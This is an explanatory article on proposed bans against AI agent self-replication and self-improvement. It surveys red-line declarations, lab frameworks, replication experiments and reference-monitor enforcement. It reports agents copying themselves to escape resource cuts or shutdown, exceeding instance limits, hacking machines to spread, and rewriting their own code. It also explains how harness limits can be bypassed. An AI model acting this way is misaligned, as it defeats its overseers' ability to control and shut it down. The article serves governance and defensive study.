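# Restricting self-replication and self-improvement in AI agents: enforcement by protocol and by policy

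## AI agents and the proposed bans on copying and improving themselves

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. It can write and run programs, browse the web, send messages and spend money on someone's behalf. It can also start another working instance of itself (self-replication) or change its own memory, tools, software or model (self-modification). Self-modification is called self-improvement when it makes the agent more capable by some stated measure. Since 2017, scientists, campaigners and AI companies have published principles and policies that would restrict these acts, either by requiring human approval or by banning them.

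### The parts of an agent and who controls them

An agent's model consists of weights, which are learned numbers stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and smaller models can run on a personal computer. A model on its own only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and returns the results to the model.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple harness that shows how the loop runs. The harness gives the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model writes down its understanding of the current state, what is still missing, what it has learned so far and its plan, then finishes with a single next action. The harness reads that action as a command to run, a message to receive or a signal that the task is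 over. If it is a command, the harness runs it on the computer and feeds the output or error text back to the model to start the next cycle.

Tools are the functions that the harness offers the model, such as a command line or a web browser. Credentials are the passwords, keys and payment details that outside services use to recognise the agent or the person behind it. They mark the difference between an agent's capability, which is what it can do when it has access, and its authority, which is what it has the permission and means to do. For example, a model may know how to rent a server but have no account to rent one with. The model, harness and tools run on one or more machines. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its harness or the machine it runs on.

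Control over these parts depends mostly on where the weights are.

| Part | Developer hosts the model | Operator holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Operator |
| Machine that runs the model | Developer, or the cloud company it rents from | Operator, or the cloud company it rents from |
| Harness | Usually the operator; the developer, if it sells the finished agent | Operator |
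| Tools | Whoever controls the harness picks them; outside companies run many of the services behind them | The same |
| Credentials | The operator supplies them; banks, cloud companies and other issuers can cancel them | The same |

An agent built on a hosted model can copy its harness to a new machine, but the copy still sends every request to the developer's server. If the developer switches that server off, both stop. For that reason, Pan and colleagues ran their replication experiments mainly on models with downloadable weights, where a complete copy can keep running after the original is gone. A developer can also refuse requests to a model it hosts, but once an operator has downloaded the weights, the developer no longer receives the operator's requests and cannot refuse them.

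Hosting gives protection only while the weights stay on the developer's machines. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes, among other safeguards, that if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, companies that automate their research should have security strong enough to stop outsiders, insiders and AI systems themselves from stealing critical AI software.

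### Why anyone would ban these acts

The case against letting AI agents copy themselves starts with the need to be able to shut them down. The simplest way to stop a misbehaving agent is to stop the machine it runs on, but this works only if someone knows every machine running the agent and can stop each one. A copy on another machine can keep running after the original is stopped. It can also make more copies, because it has the same functions as the original.

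However, copying alone does not make an agent dangerous. People start thousands of instances of the same model every day, and an instance that nobody pays for soon loses its server. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore describes the danger as replication combined with the ability to survive, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep running and grow, and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. This concern applies most to agents whose weights are already outside the developer's control, and much less to agents that depend on a server the developer can switch off.

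The case against self-modification is that safety test results no longer apply once an agent has changed. A developer tests a particular model, in a particular harness, with particular tools. Pan and colleagues cite a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others that systems that lacked an ability in tests may well show it in a slightly different setting. An agent that rewrites its harness, adds a tool or trains a successor has produced something that nobody has tested. The change may also remove a safeguard, intentionally or not.

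If AI systems do most of the research inside a laboratory, new abilities and risks could appear faster than people can test for them. OpenAI gives this as its reason for tracking self-improvement. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that each version of its Claude models might soon build the next one without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The risks of self-improvement listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) include jumps in capability that outpace understanding and control.

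Older accounts went further and predicted that an AI would improve itself of its own accord, because greater ability is useful for almost any goal. They expected each round of improvement to make the next one easier until nobody could control the result. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this prediction in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), and adds that attention to unimportant paths to danger can draw attention away from the important ones. His objection is about what an AI would want, so it weakens the case for fearing runaway self-improvement that an AI starts on its own. It does little to address the scenario the laboratories describe, in which a company sets its systems to improve themselves because it hopes to gain.

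### The written prohibitions

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is an early and much-cited list of 23 principles from a conference in California. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves recursively "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". It does not ban such systems, and it does not cover systems that copy themselves slowly or without being designed to.

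The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the Beijing statement, says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly give their "approval and assistance". The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued it in March 2024. A system that could copy itself without that approval and assistance would break the rule even if it had never done so. Human approval alone is not enough if the system then does all the work itself. The rule also covers the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, including by training a successor, but this part of the text does not cover weaker new systems.

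The scientists in Beijing also sketched how governments might enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and would open their markets only to countries whose rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a red line.

Later texts vary the formula:

- The World Economic Forum (2025) names "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that red lines should exclude, without saying who authorises.
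- The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers offer as one example a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. They drop the requirement of human assistance, and they add that the campaign endorses no specific red line.
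- *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Hardin (2026) announced in March for a coalition of faith groups, unions and AI thinkers, is the strictest. Designers must not build systems that can self-replicate or autonomously self-improve, and the clause has no exception for approval.
- The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) is much narrower. It opposes only fully automated recursive self-improvement, and only where nobody has the means to monitor and halt it. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that it came out of a July meeting of more than 200 Nobel laureates, AI researchers and others.

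An agent that rewrites its own harness under supervision, with its operator's blanket permission, would comply with the Rome text, arguably violate the Beijing one, and probably violate the Pro-Human one. So far, there is more agreement that there should be a red line than on where to draw it.

The best-known appeal from within the AI industry, "Pacing the Frontier", does not call for a ban. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it in late July 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In the full text, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, should that become necessary. They write that the world lacks such tools today, and they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

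### What the laboratories have committed themselves to

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security controls. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research, indicated either by a superhuman research agent or by a generational improvement in models, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both thresholds depend on how much the AI speeds up research, not on whether a human approved a given change, which is the test set in Beijing.

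Replication ranks lower in OpenAI's framework. An earlier version, which Pan and colleagues cite, counted it among the critical risks. In April 2025 OpenAI moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a list of research topics because it said its account of the danger was not yet mature. The only response OpenAI lists there is to promote the topic to a tracked category, so replication by itself does not trigger a halt.

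Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic lists four earlier versions since February. The policy now combines recommendations for the whole industry with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), GovAI's analysis of the February version, describes what Anthropic promises to do at its threshold for automated research, regardless of its competitors. Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its own roadmap, which is a much weaker commitment than a halt. Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework and has tested its Gemini models for what it calls self-proliferation.

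OpenAI's public statements have since gone beyond its framework. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet reached fully autonomous self-improvement and that the company should not pursue it until doing so is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026). On November 30, it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, starting with a threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

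### The law in December 2026

No law in force appears to forbid an agent from copying or improving itself, or a company from building one that can. The closest laws place duties on developers of the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves as one such risk. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company meets both laws. Ordinary criminal law also covers some of the means an agent might use, since breaking into another person's server is an offence in most countries whatever the intruder wants to run there.

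Lawmakers themselves seem to see the gap. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree among themselves on a pace of development, and said such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their request suggests that their own laws do not set a pace. The same month, the Chinese standards body TC260 wrote that recursive self-improvement "demands attention and vigilance", a passage quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The passage expresses concern but is not binding.

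### Rules that depend on willingness

One of these voluntary rules came under strain in the summer of 2026, in the related field of cybersecurity. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) discusses the incident alongside OpenAI's pledge to halt development at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said another model, Astra, might have reached that level, and that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It complained that the pause had put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, and Anews reports that it cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

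So the policy had some effect, but the company it binds also wrote it, judges when it applies and can change it. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism about self-improvement. Outside bodies help test OpenAI's models for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. OpenAI also never defined which safeguards would satisfy the Critical standard.

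The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would close such gaps with a treaty, national regulators who license and punish, and an international body that verifies compliance. These measures would bind companies that regulators can find and inspect. They would do less to stop an operator who is unwilling to comply, has downloaded a model's weights, has signed no framework, and can remove the harness's instructions against copying.

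## What counts as self-replication and what counts as self-improvement

The written bans barely define "copy" and "improve". A regulator can work with loose definitions because it judges cases afterwards, but a computer that has to allow or refuse a request when it arrives must be programmed in advance with the events to look for. Choosing those events is difficult because agents start extra instances and rewrite their own notes during everyday work.

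### Four parameters of replication

Researchers have defined self-replication in several ways. For Pan and colleagues, an agent replicates when it autonomously creates a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it has access to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, define it as reproducing the weights, code and software environment on other machines without human supervision. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has in mind copies that can themselves replicate across the internet. These definitions differ along four parameters:

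- What the agent copies. It may copy only its instructions, its harness too, or the harness and the weights together. Only the last is a complete copy, and the copy has to run, since a weights file on a disk does nothing.
- Where the copy runs. It may share a machine with the original, run on another machine that the same operator controls, or run on a stranger's machine. The location determines who can stop it.
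- Who authorised it. An operator may approve one particular copy, give standing permission, say nothing, or forbid copying.
- Whether the copy can copy again. An agent that starts ten copies that cannot reproduce leaves ten copies. If every instance makes one more each day, a single agent becomes 1,024 after ten days.

Pan and colleagues insisted on "the same functions" because of the last parameter. In their view, an agent that merely installs a downloaded model has not produced anything that could continue the process.

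In the broad sense, starting any further instance counts as replication. The bans are mainly a response to a much narrower case, in which a complete copy is made without permission on a machine the operator does not control, and can go on copying itself. People who disagree about whether AI "can already replicate" are often using different definitions that fall between these two.

### Four borderline cases

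Many agents split up a job by starting a second instance of the same model, known as a sub-agent. It gets its own instructions, works on one part, returns a result and ends. This is self-replication in the broad sense, though the operator has usually switched the feature on and the copy runs where the original does. The risk depends largely on whether the harness also gives the sub-agent the tool for starting sub-agents. If the developer hosts the model, starting a sub-agent doesn't move any weights. It only sends the developer's server a new series of requests, which may look like any other conversation.

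The second case is an agent that adds instances of itself when demand rises, as cloud software did for websites long before language models existed. Zhang and colleagues put agents in charge of their own service on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one, and raised the load. They told the agents to restore the service to a healthy state, without mentioning replication. Claude Sonnet 4 restored it in all ten trials, starting 20 new instances in total and never more than the task required. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b also succeeded in all ten, but it started 66 instances and exceeded the requirement every time. A ban on starting instances would have stopped both agents from doing their job, whereas a limit on the number would have stopped only Qwen.

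An agent that schedules its own restart may never have two instances running at once, so by a simple count it has not replicated. However, a timer can bring it back after its operator shuts it down. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, scores replication and persistence on separate scales and includes scheduled relaunch among its tasks. That separation seems right, because a restart is a way of persisting. A rule meant to protect the ability to shut agents down therefore has to explicitly cover restarts as well as copying.

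The hardest case is a hosted model that installs another model's weights. An agent built on Claude or GPT cannot reach its own weights, but it can install a downloadable model on a new machine and give that model a copy of its own harness and instructions. The new agent is not a copy of the first, so a rule against an agent copying "itself" would not cover it. Nor would the Beijing statement's clause on creating new AI systems, if the installed model is clearly weaker. Yet switching off the new agent poses the same problem as switching off a true copy. A rule against starting any agent without permission would cover this case. It is also easier to apply automatically, because detecting that a program has started is easier than determining whether it is "the same" agent.

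### Tests of whether agents can replicate

Early tests measured the component skills of self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing an agent on new machines, and keeping it there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 families when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up an agent that would keep running.

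UK AISI, which ran the project, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies where it could. It concludes from the benchmark that a model that cannot do every component task probably cannot replicate, but that success on all of them would not prove that it can. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

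Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested the whole sequence. They told each of 32 systems to replicate, gave it no procedure, and let it work alone for a limited time, two hours for the larger models. A trial succeeded if the model and its harness were both running and answering requests in the target container, a sealed-off compartment of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Eleven systems could replicate, and success rates rose with size, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

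An earlier Fudan experiment, published in December 2024, found rates of 50% and 90% for two models. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* points out that those models were following orders. The 32 systems in the main test were also following orders. The researchers also supplied a machine that the agent could reach, so it produced complete copies without having to break into a computer or pay for one.

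In May 2026, Palisade Research tested agents that had to break into a target computer before copying a model onto it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate of the leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Those models are hosted, so Palisade had them install the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of downloadable models, instead of their own. According to Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%. Agents that copied their own weights succeeded less often than Claude Opus 4.6, at 33% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and between 6% and 19% for a larger but slightly older one.

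The 81% thus measures how well an agent can break into a computer and set up another agent there. For self-replication in the strict sense, the best figure is 33%. The difference affects how a chain grows, because an Opus agent that installs Qwen leaves behind a Qwen agent, which should succeed at the next step at Qwen's rate. Chains did form, and in one run a Qwen agent moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country and taking about 50 minutes per successful move.

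Palisade also simplified the task by using target computers with weak defences and telling the agents which machines to attack and that they should replicate. Its public simulator, in which Opus produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, assumes an unlimited supply of such targets. Palisade calls this result an upper limit.

Both the Fudan and the Palisade experiments needed machines powerful enough to run the model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. They tested two parts of the problem separately. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, ranging from hobbyists' boards to data-centre processors.

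The other experiment, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, tested whether an agent running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could spread across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. None of the other downloadable models Anthropic tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Anthropic had also deliberately left the devices open to access, and The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the tests left out some security steps.

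Zhou and Freeman write that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps needed to copy themselves across household devices but make mistakes when combining them. Anthropic has not shown a small model doing the whole task, and Zhou and Freeman do not say that it has. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

Even then, such a replicator would be slow. Fifteen Android TV boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second with a 26-billion-parameter model. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic estimates the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours on such boxes just to set itself up on a new host. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days, and they worry mainly that nobody could shut down all the copies from one place.

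An academic prototype comes closer to the strict definition. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a computer virus, developed by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, that uses downloadable models to break into machines. It runs those models on the machines it has taken over, so it does not depend on a server that somebody else could switch off.

### Copying that nobody asked for

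These tests all measure ability, and a model that copies itself on command nine times out of ten might never do so without being told to. Zhang and colleagues tested for this uninstructed replication in a second scenario, in which an automatic process kept scaling down the agent's service to free up resources. The agent was instructed to keep its service continuously available and warned that such cuts might happen, but the instructions again did not mention replication. The researchers counted it as an escape if the agent set up a new, separate deployment of its service that the process was not cutting.

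Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, escaped in 70% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Neither model had exceeded the required number of instances under heavy load, but in this scenario they did so in 70% and 90% of trials respectively. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, highlight a different failure in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started too many instances in 80% of trials but escaped in only 20%, so most of its copies did not solve the problem. Across both scenarios, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 models they tested have a marked tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

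That conclusion is stronger than the design supports. The agents had control of the cluster and an instruction to keep a service running, and starting more copies of the service is the obvious way to do that. The results show that agents will use copying when the task rewards it and that some are careless about how much they copy, but not that the agents wanted to survive. Some of the copies were also incomplete. The study's definition includes the weights, but the hosted models stayed on their developers' servers, so the agents copied only the service around the model.

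In the heavy-load scenario, Zhang and colleagues also told four of the models not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding instances. OpenAI's o4-mini added them in 20% of trials, down from 90%. The rate rose to 30%, a difference of one trial in ten, when the researchers added that failure would mean shutdown. The paper's text describes the Claude models as having ceased all replication, but its results show Claude Sonnet 4 still adding instances in every trial, though never more than the task needed. A Qwen model also kept adding instances in 90% of trials. This matters for protocols because an instruction in the prompt changed what some of these models did and left others almost unaffected.

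Sources disagree about whether agents ever replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. But Transformer reports that UK AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting replication spontaneously. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "spontaneous", since Pan and colleagues built their scenario to test whether a threat of shutdown would provoke copying.

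### Self-modification and self-improvement

Whether a self-modification is also a self-improvement depends on the measure. A change can make an agent faster but less accurate, or better at coding but easier to deceive. Self-modifications happen at four layers, which differ in how much access the agent needs.

The easiest layer to change is memory and prompts, the text that the agent reads before it acts. In one of Anthropic's October tests, instances of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model read notes left by earlier instances. Their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. By that measure this was self-improvement, although only text passed from one instance to the next.

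In another experiment, it was less clear whether the agents' changes to themselves were improvements. Liu and colleagues let agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, take part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each OpenClaw agent can edit a file that describes its identity and values. Agents running more capable models rewrote this file in response to what they read, while agents running weaker models mostly left it unchanged. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked them with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often than with the original file. For one Qwen model, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

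The agents had become safer by that measure, though perhaps only because of what they happened to read. About a third of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety, and Liu and colleagues suspect that human interference affected the mix of posts. They also found that what the agents learned ended up in six kinds of places, including notes, logs and program code, which makes the changes hard to monitor.

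Tools and the harness form the second layer. An agent that writes a small program and saves it for later has given itself a new tool. Liu and colleagues found that agents tended to reuse unsafe tools they had made earlier, even in sensitive tasks, and sometimes adopted outside code without noticing its hidden dangers. Changes to the harness can go further. For example, an agent could remove a step that requires human confirmation. That would be self-modification, and it might also count as improvement if measured by tasks completed per hour.

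The third layer is the weights. Changing them usually means further training on new examples, which requires suitable processors and either the weights file or a training service. An agent could do this if its operator had the weights file and gave it the file and the computing time. Training produces a different file, and the resulting model often behaves differently in areas the training was not about.

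At the fourth layer, the agent trains a successor. The original need not change and can keep running beside the new model, so some people would hesitate to call this *self*-improvement. The laboratories include it because they are concerned about the sequence of models, each helping to build a better one. The term "recursive self-improvement" mostly refers to this layer.

### When a laboratory's AI writes most of its code

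In Anthropic's June 2026 account of this process, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They see the company heading towards recursive self-improvement, which Axios quotes them as placing "in the near future". Tom's Hardware, covering the same account, describes the present trend as early movement in that direction.

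There is a fair case for calling Claude's coding work self-improvement already. The code Claude writes presumably includes some of the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and if the next Claude is more capable, a model has helped produce a better successor. A definition that requires the model to do all the work would exclude almost everything until no humans were involved, which is too late for a useful warning.

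The case against counting this as self-improvement is that the figures measure only code. They don't cover who chose the experiments, decided which results to trust or allocated the processors. Those decisions may matter more to the next model than the number of lines, so progress may not increase eightfold just because the amount of code did. Programmers have also used software to build better software for decades, and nobody says that a compiler improves itself when its developers use it to build the next version.

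On balance, this is a company improving its models with the models' help. If the people at Anthropic stopped working, the models would presumably not continue producing successors on their own. But the 80% could rise to 99% without the description changing on any particular day. The Beijing rule, which requires human "approval and assistance", would not identify such a day either, since a person could keep approving and assisting while doing less and less. OpenAI's threshold of a much faster generational improvement avoids this problem by measuring the pace of research, but people assess that pace over months.

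### Events that a machine can recognise

Most of the acts above produce an event somewhere, such as a request, a file transfer or a change to a file. A machine can act on such an event if it is located where the event occurs.

| Act | Event | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a sub-agent or another instance | A request to the harness or cluster | Whether the task needs it |
| Copying weights to another machine | A transfer of many gigabytes | Whether a person wanted it |
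| Running a copy on a rented server | An order and a payment | What the customer will run there |
| Running a copy on a stranger's device | A new program and unusual traffic | Everything, if nobody watches the device |
| Scheduling a restart | A new entry in the machine's list of timed jobs | Whether it would defeat a shutdown |
| Changing memory or prompts | A change to stored text | What the text will lead the agent to do |
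| Changing tools, harness or weights | A file that no longer matches its approved version | Whether the new version is better or worse |
| Training a successor | A long job on many processors | How much of the work people directed |

Tom's Hardware notes that a replicator would be easy to notice because of the traffic involved in spreading weight files of several gigabytes and in sharing one model between devices. But Zhou and Freeman point out that a copy could also download its weights from a public site, where the transfer would look like one of the many downloads people make every day.

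A system can check whether an agent had permission to start an instance only if someone records that permission, for example by issuing an approval that each start request must carry. It can also check whether the new instance is the same agent if it keeps a lineage, a record of which agent started or replaced which. Improvement is harder to check because the system can record only the change itself, and finding out whether the agent got better requires testing it before and after. The system can therefore refuse unapproved changes, but it generally cannot identify which changes would make the agent more capable.

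## The difference between a rule in a policy and a rule in a protocol

A system that can recognise a forbidden request also needs a way to refuse it, and it matters who controls the refusal. We can tell whether a rule depends on anyone's willingness to follow it by asking who would have to do what to break it.

A rule is a policy rule if the agent or its operator could break it just by deciding to. Policy rules may still work well, because most companies obey most laws and most models follow most instructions. A rule is a protocol rule if breaking it would also require a component or party outside the rule-breaker's control to fail, be tricked or give in. A protocol in this sense can be an internet standard, but it can also be a program on a company's own server that the rule-breaker cannot change.

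*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between voluntary and enforced compliance. Compliance is voluntary if the agent can choose whether to call a checking program, and enforced if none of its actions can run without passing through that program. The paper offers a conceptual framework without experiments, but the distinction does not depend on experimental results.

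### One rule in four places

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent and sets a rule that no more than three copies of the agent may run at once and that nobody may change the agent's code (its harness and tools) without an engineer's approval. The company could put this rule in four places.

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the rule in its prompt, for example by telling it never to start a fourth copy or edit its own code. The model's developer could also train the model to respect such limits. Either way, one wrong command from the model is enough to break the rule, because the harness runs whatever command it receives. The model might write that command because it misread the rule, because the task seemed to require it, or because a web page it was reading contained an instruction to do so. Kaptein and colleagues write that a prompt makes violations less likely but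 cannot stop one. In the Shanghai experiments, for example, the same instruction stopped one model and barely affected another.

In the harness, the limit becomes program code. The tool for starting sub-agents keeps a count and returns an error on the fourth request, however the model phrases it. But a coding agent usually has a command line too, and could use it to start another copy of the harness, bypassing the tool's count. Since its job includes editing files, it could also change the three to a four in the file that contains the limit. It could do this without bad intent. For example, an agent told to speed up a slow test run might treat the limit as a bug. Kaptein and colleagues call such checks self-regulation, because they run inside the agent's own process.

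*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports that the agent driving an experimental worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers had to keep the worm from escaping, so they could not rely on any safeguard within the agent's reach. They concluded that containment has to come from "a privilege domain the agent cannot reach", meaning a part of the system where the agent's permissions do not apply. Whether a harness qualifies depends on where it runs. If the agent's commands run in a sealed container and the harness runs outside it, the agent cannot edit the harness, and a limit there works much like one in a separate service.

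To build such a service, the company could put a small launcher program on a machine that the agent cannot log in to, and give it the only credential that can start agents. The launcher counts the live copies and refuses to start a fourth. Before starting a copy, it computes a hash of the agent's code, a short string of characters that changes if the code changes. It then compares this with the hash of the version the engineer approved. Kaptein and colleagues propose a similar check at the start of each task, with a new hash registered for every approved change. If an agent altered its code during a task, this check would not detect the change until the next task, unless the files were also read-only while the agent ran.

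The approval needs protection as well. If the engineer approves changes by email and the agent can send email from the engineer's account, the agent can approve its own changes. *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026), a discussion draft for community groups at the web standards body W3C, proposes that owners confirm changes to an agent's limits through a channel the agent can neither use nor imitate. With the approvals protected too, the agent would have to find a flaw in the launcher, steal a credential, or find somewhere else to run programs, such as an account with an outside cloud company, to get around the rule.

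The company can also have outsiders check the rule. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's developer could issue the company three keys, each valid for one live session, and refuse a fourth. A fourth copy could then run only if the developer made an exception or failed to notice two copies taking turns with one key. The agent's code is harder for outsiders to check, because they see the agent's requests but not its files. They would need proof of which code was running, such as a signed statement from the machine's hardware, called an attestation.

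If the company itself wants a fourth copy, it can delete the sentence from the prompt, edit the harness and raise the number in the launcher without asking anyone. A limit in the launcher is therefore a protocol rule for the agent but a policy rule for the company, and calling a rule "enforced" means little without saying against whom. The outsiders' checks bind the company too, but only while it needs the outsiders to run a copy. If it has the weights and a machine to run them on, it can start another copy without anyone's consent.

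### Three conditions for an enforcement point

The launcher is an enforcement point, a component that sees every relevant request and can refuse it. The classic account of what such a component needs comes from a panel that studied computer security for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) therefore treats as a threat the "malicious user" who has legitimate access to the machine and tries to seize control of it by programming. A coding agent is in much the same position, even if it has no hostile aim, because it is allowed on the machine and can run programs that nobody has reviewed.

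Anderson's solution is a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- The system must always consult it. The launcher fails this condition if there is any other way to start a copy. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same conditions. If the company's engineers have a script that starts agents directly, that script needs as much protection as the launcher.
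- It must be tamper-proof. If the agent can change the launcher's code, its count of live copies or its list of approved hashes, the launcher's refusals mean nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, or that the system always consults it.

Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635 with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read from a disk or print a page, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always apply the check. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and teams testing its security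 had already broken in several times.

If a team breaks into a system, it has proved the system insecure, but if it finds no way in, Anderson points out, the system's security is unknown. The third condition therefore requires a component small enough to check in full, which favours simple rules. A program can enforce "no more than three copies" with a counter, but enforcing "no more copies than the task needs" takes judgement. A program with that kind of judgement would probably be another language model, which nobody can test completely.

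The conditions also assume that someone guards the machine. Anderson leaves physical protection and user identification outside the reference monitor concept, to be handled by other means. A reference monitor can therefore restrict the agent, but an operator who owns the machine can replace the monitor.

Kaptein and colleagues similarly admit that, in their own design, an agent that can write code might get around the program that checks its actions by calling a service directly or starting a new process. They say they assume, rather than prove, that the system is built so that the program intercepts every action.

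### Who chose the number three

The launcher would work equally well with a limit of five or five hundred. Since around 1970, designers of operating systems have distinguished a mechanism like this, which can allow or refuse requests, from the policy, which is the decision about which requests to allow. (Here "policy" means the content of a decision, whereas a policy rule is one that holds only if those it governs are willing to follow it.) *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974) describes an early example, an operating system from Carnegie Mellon University. Hydra's core, the kernel, supplied mechanisms for protecting every object in the system from improper use. Its designers kept policy separate so that programmers could experiment with new policies without rewriting the kernel.

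The separation also helps with the launcher, because the company can change the number without changing or retesting the code that enforces it.

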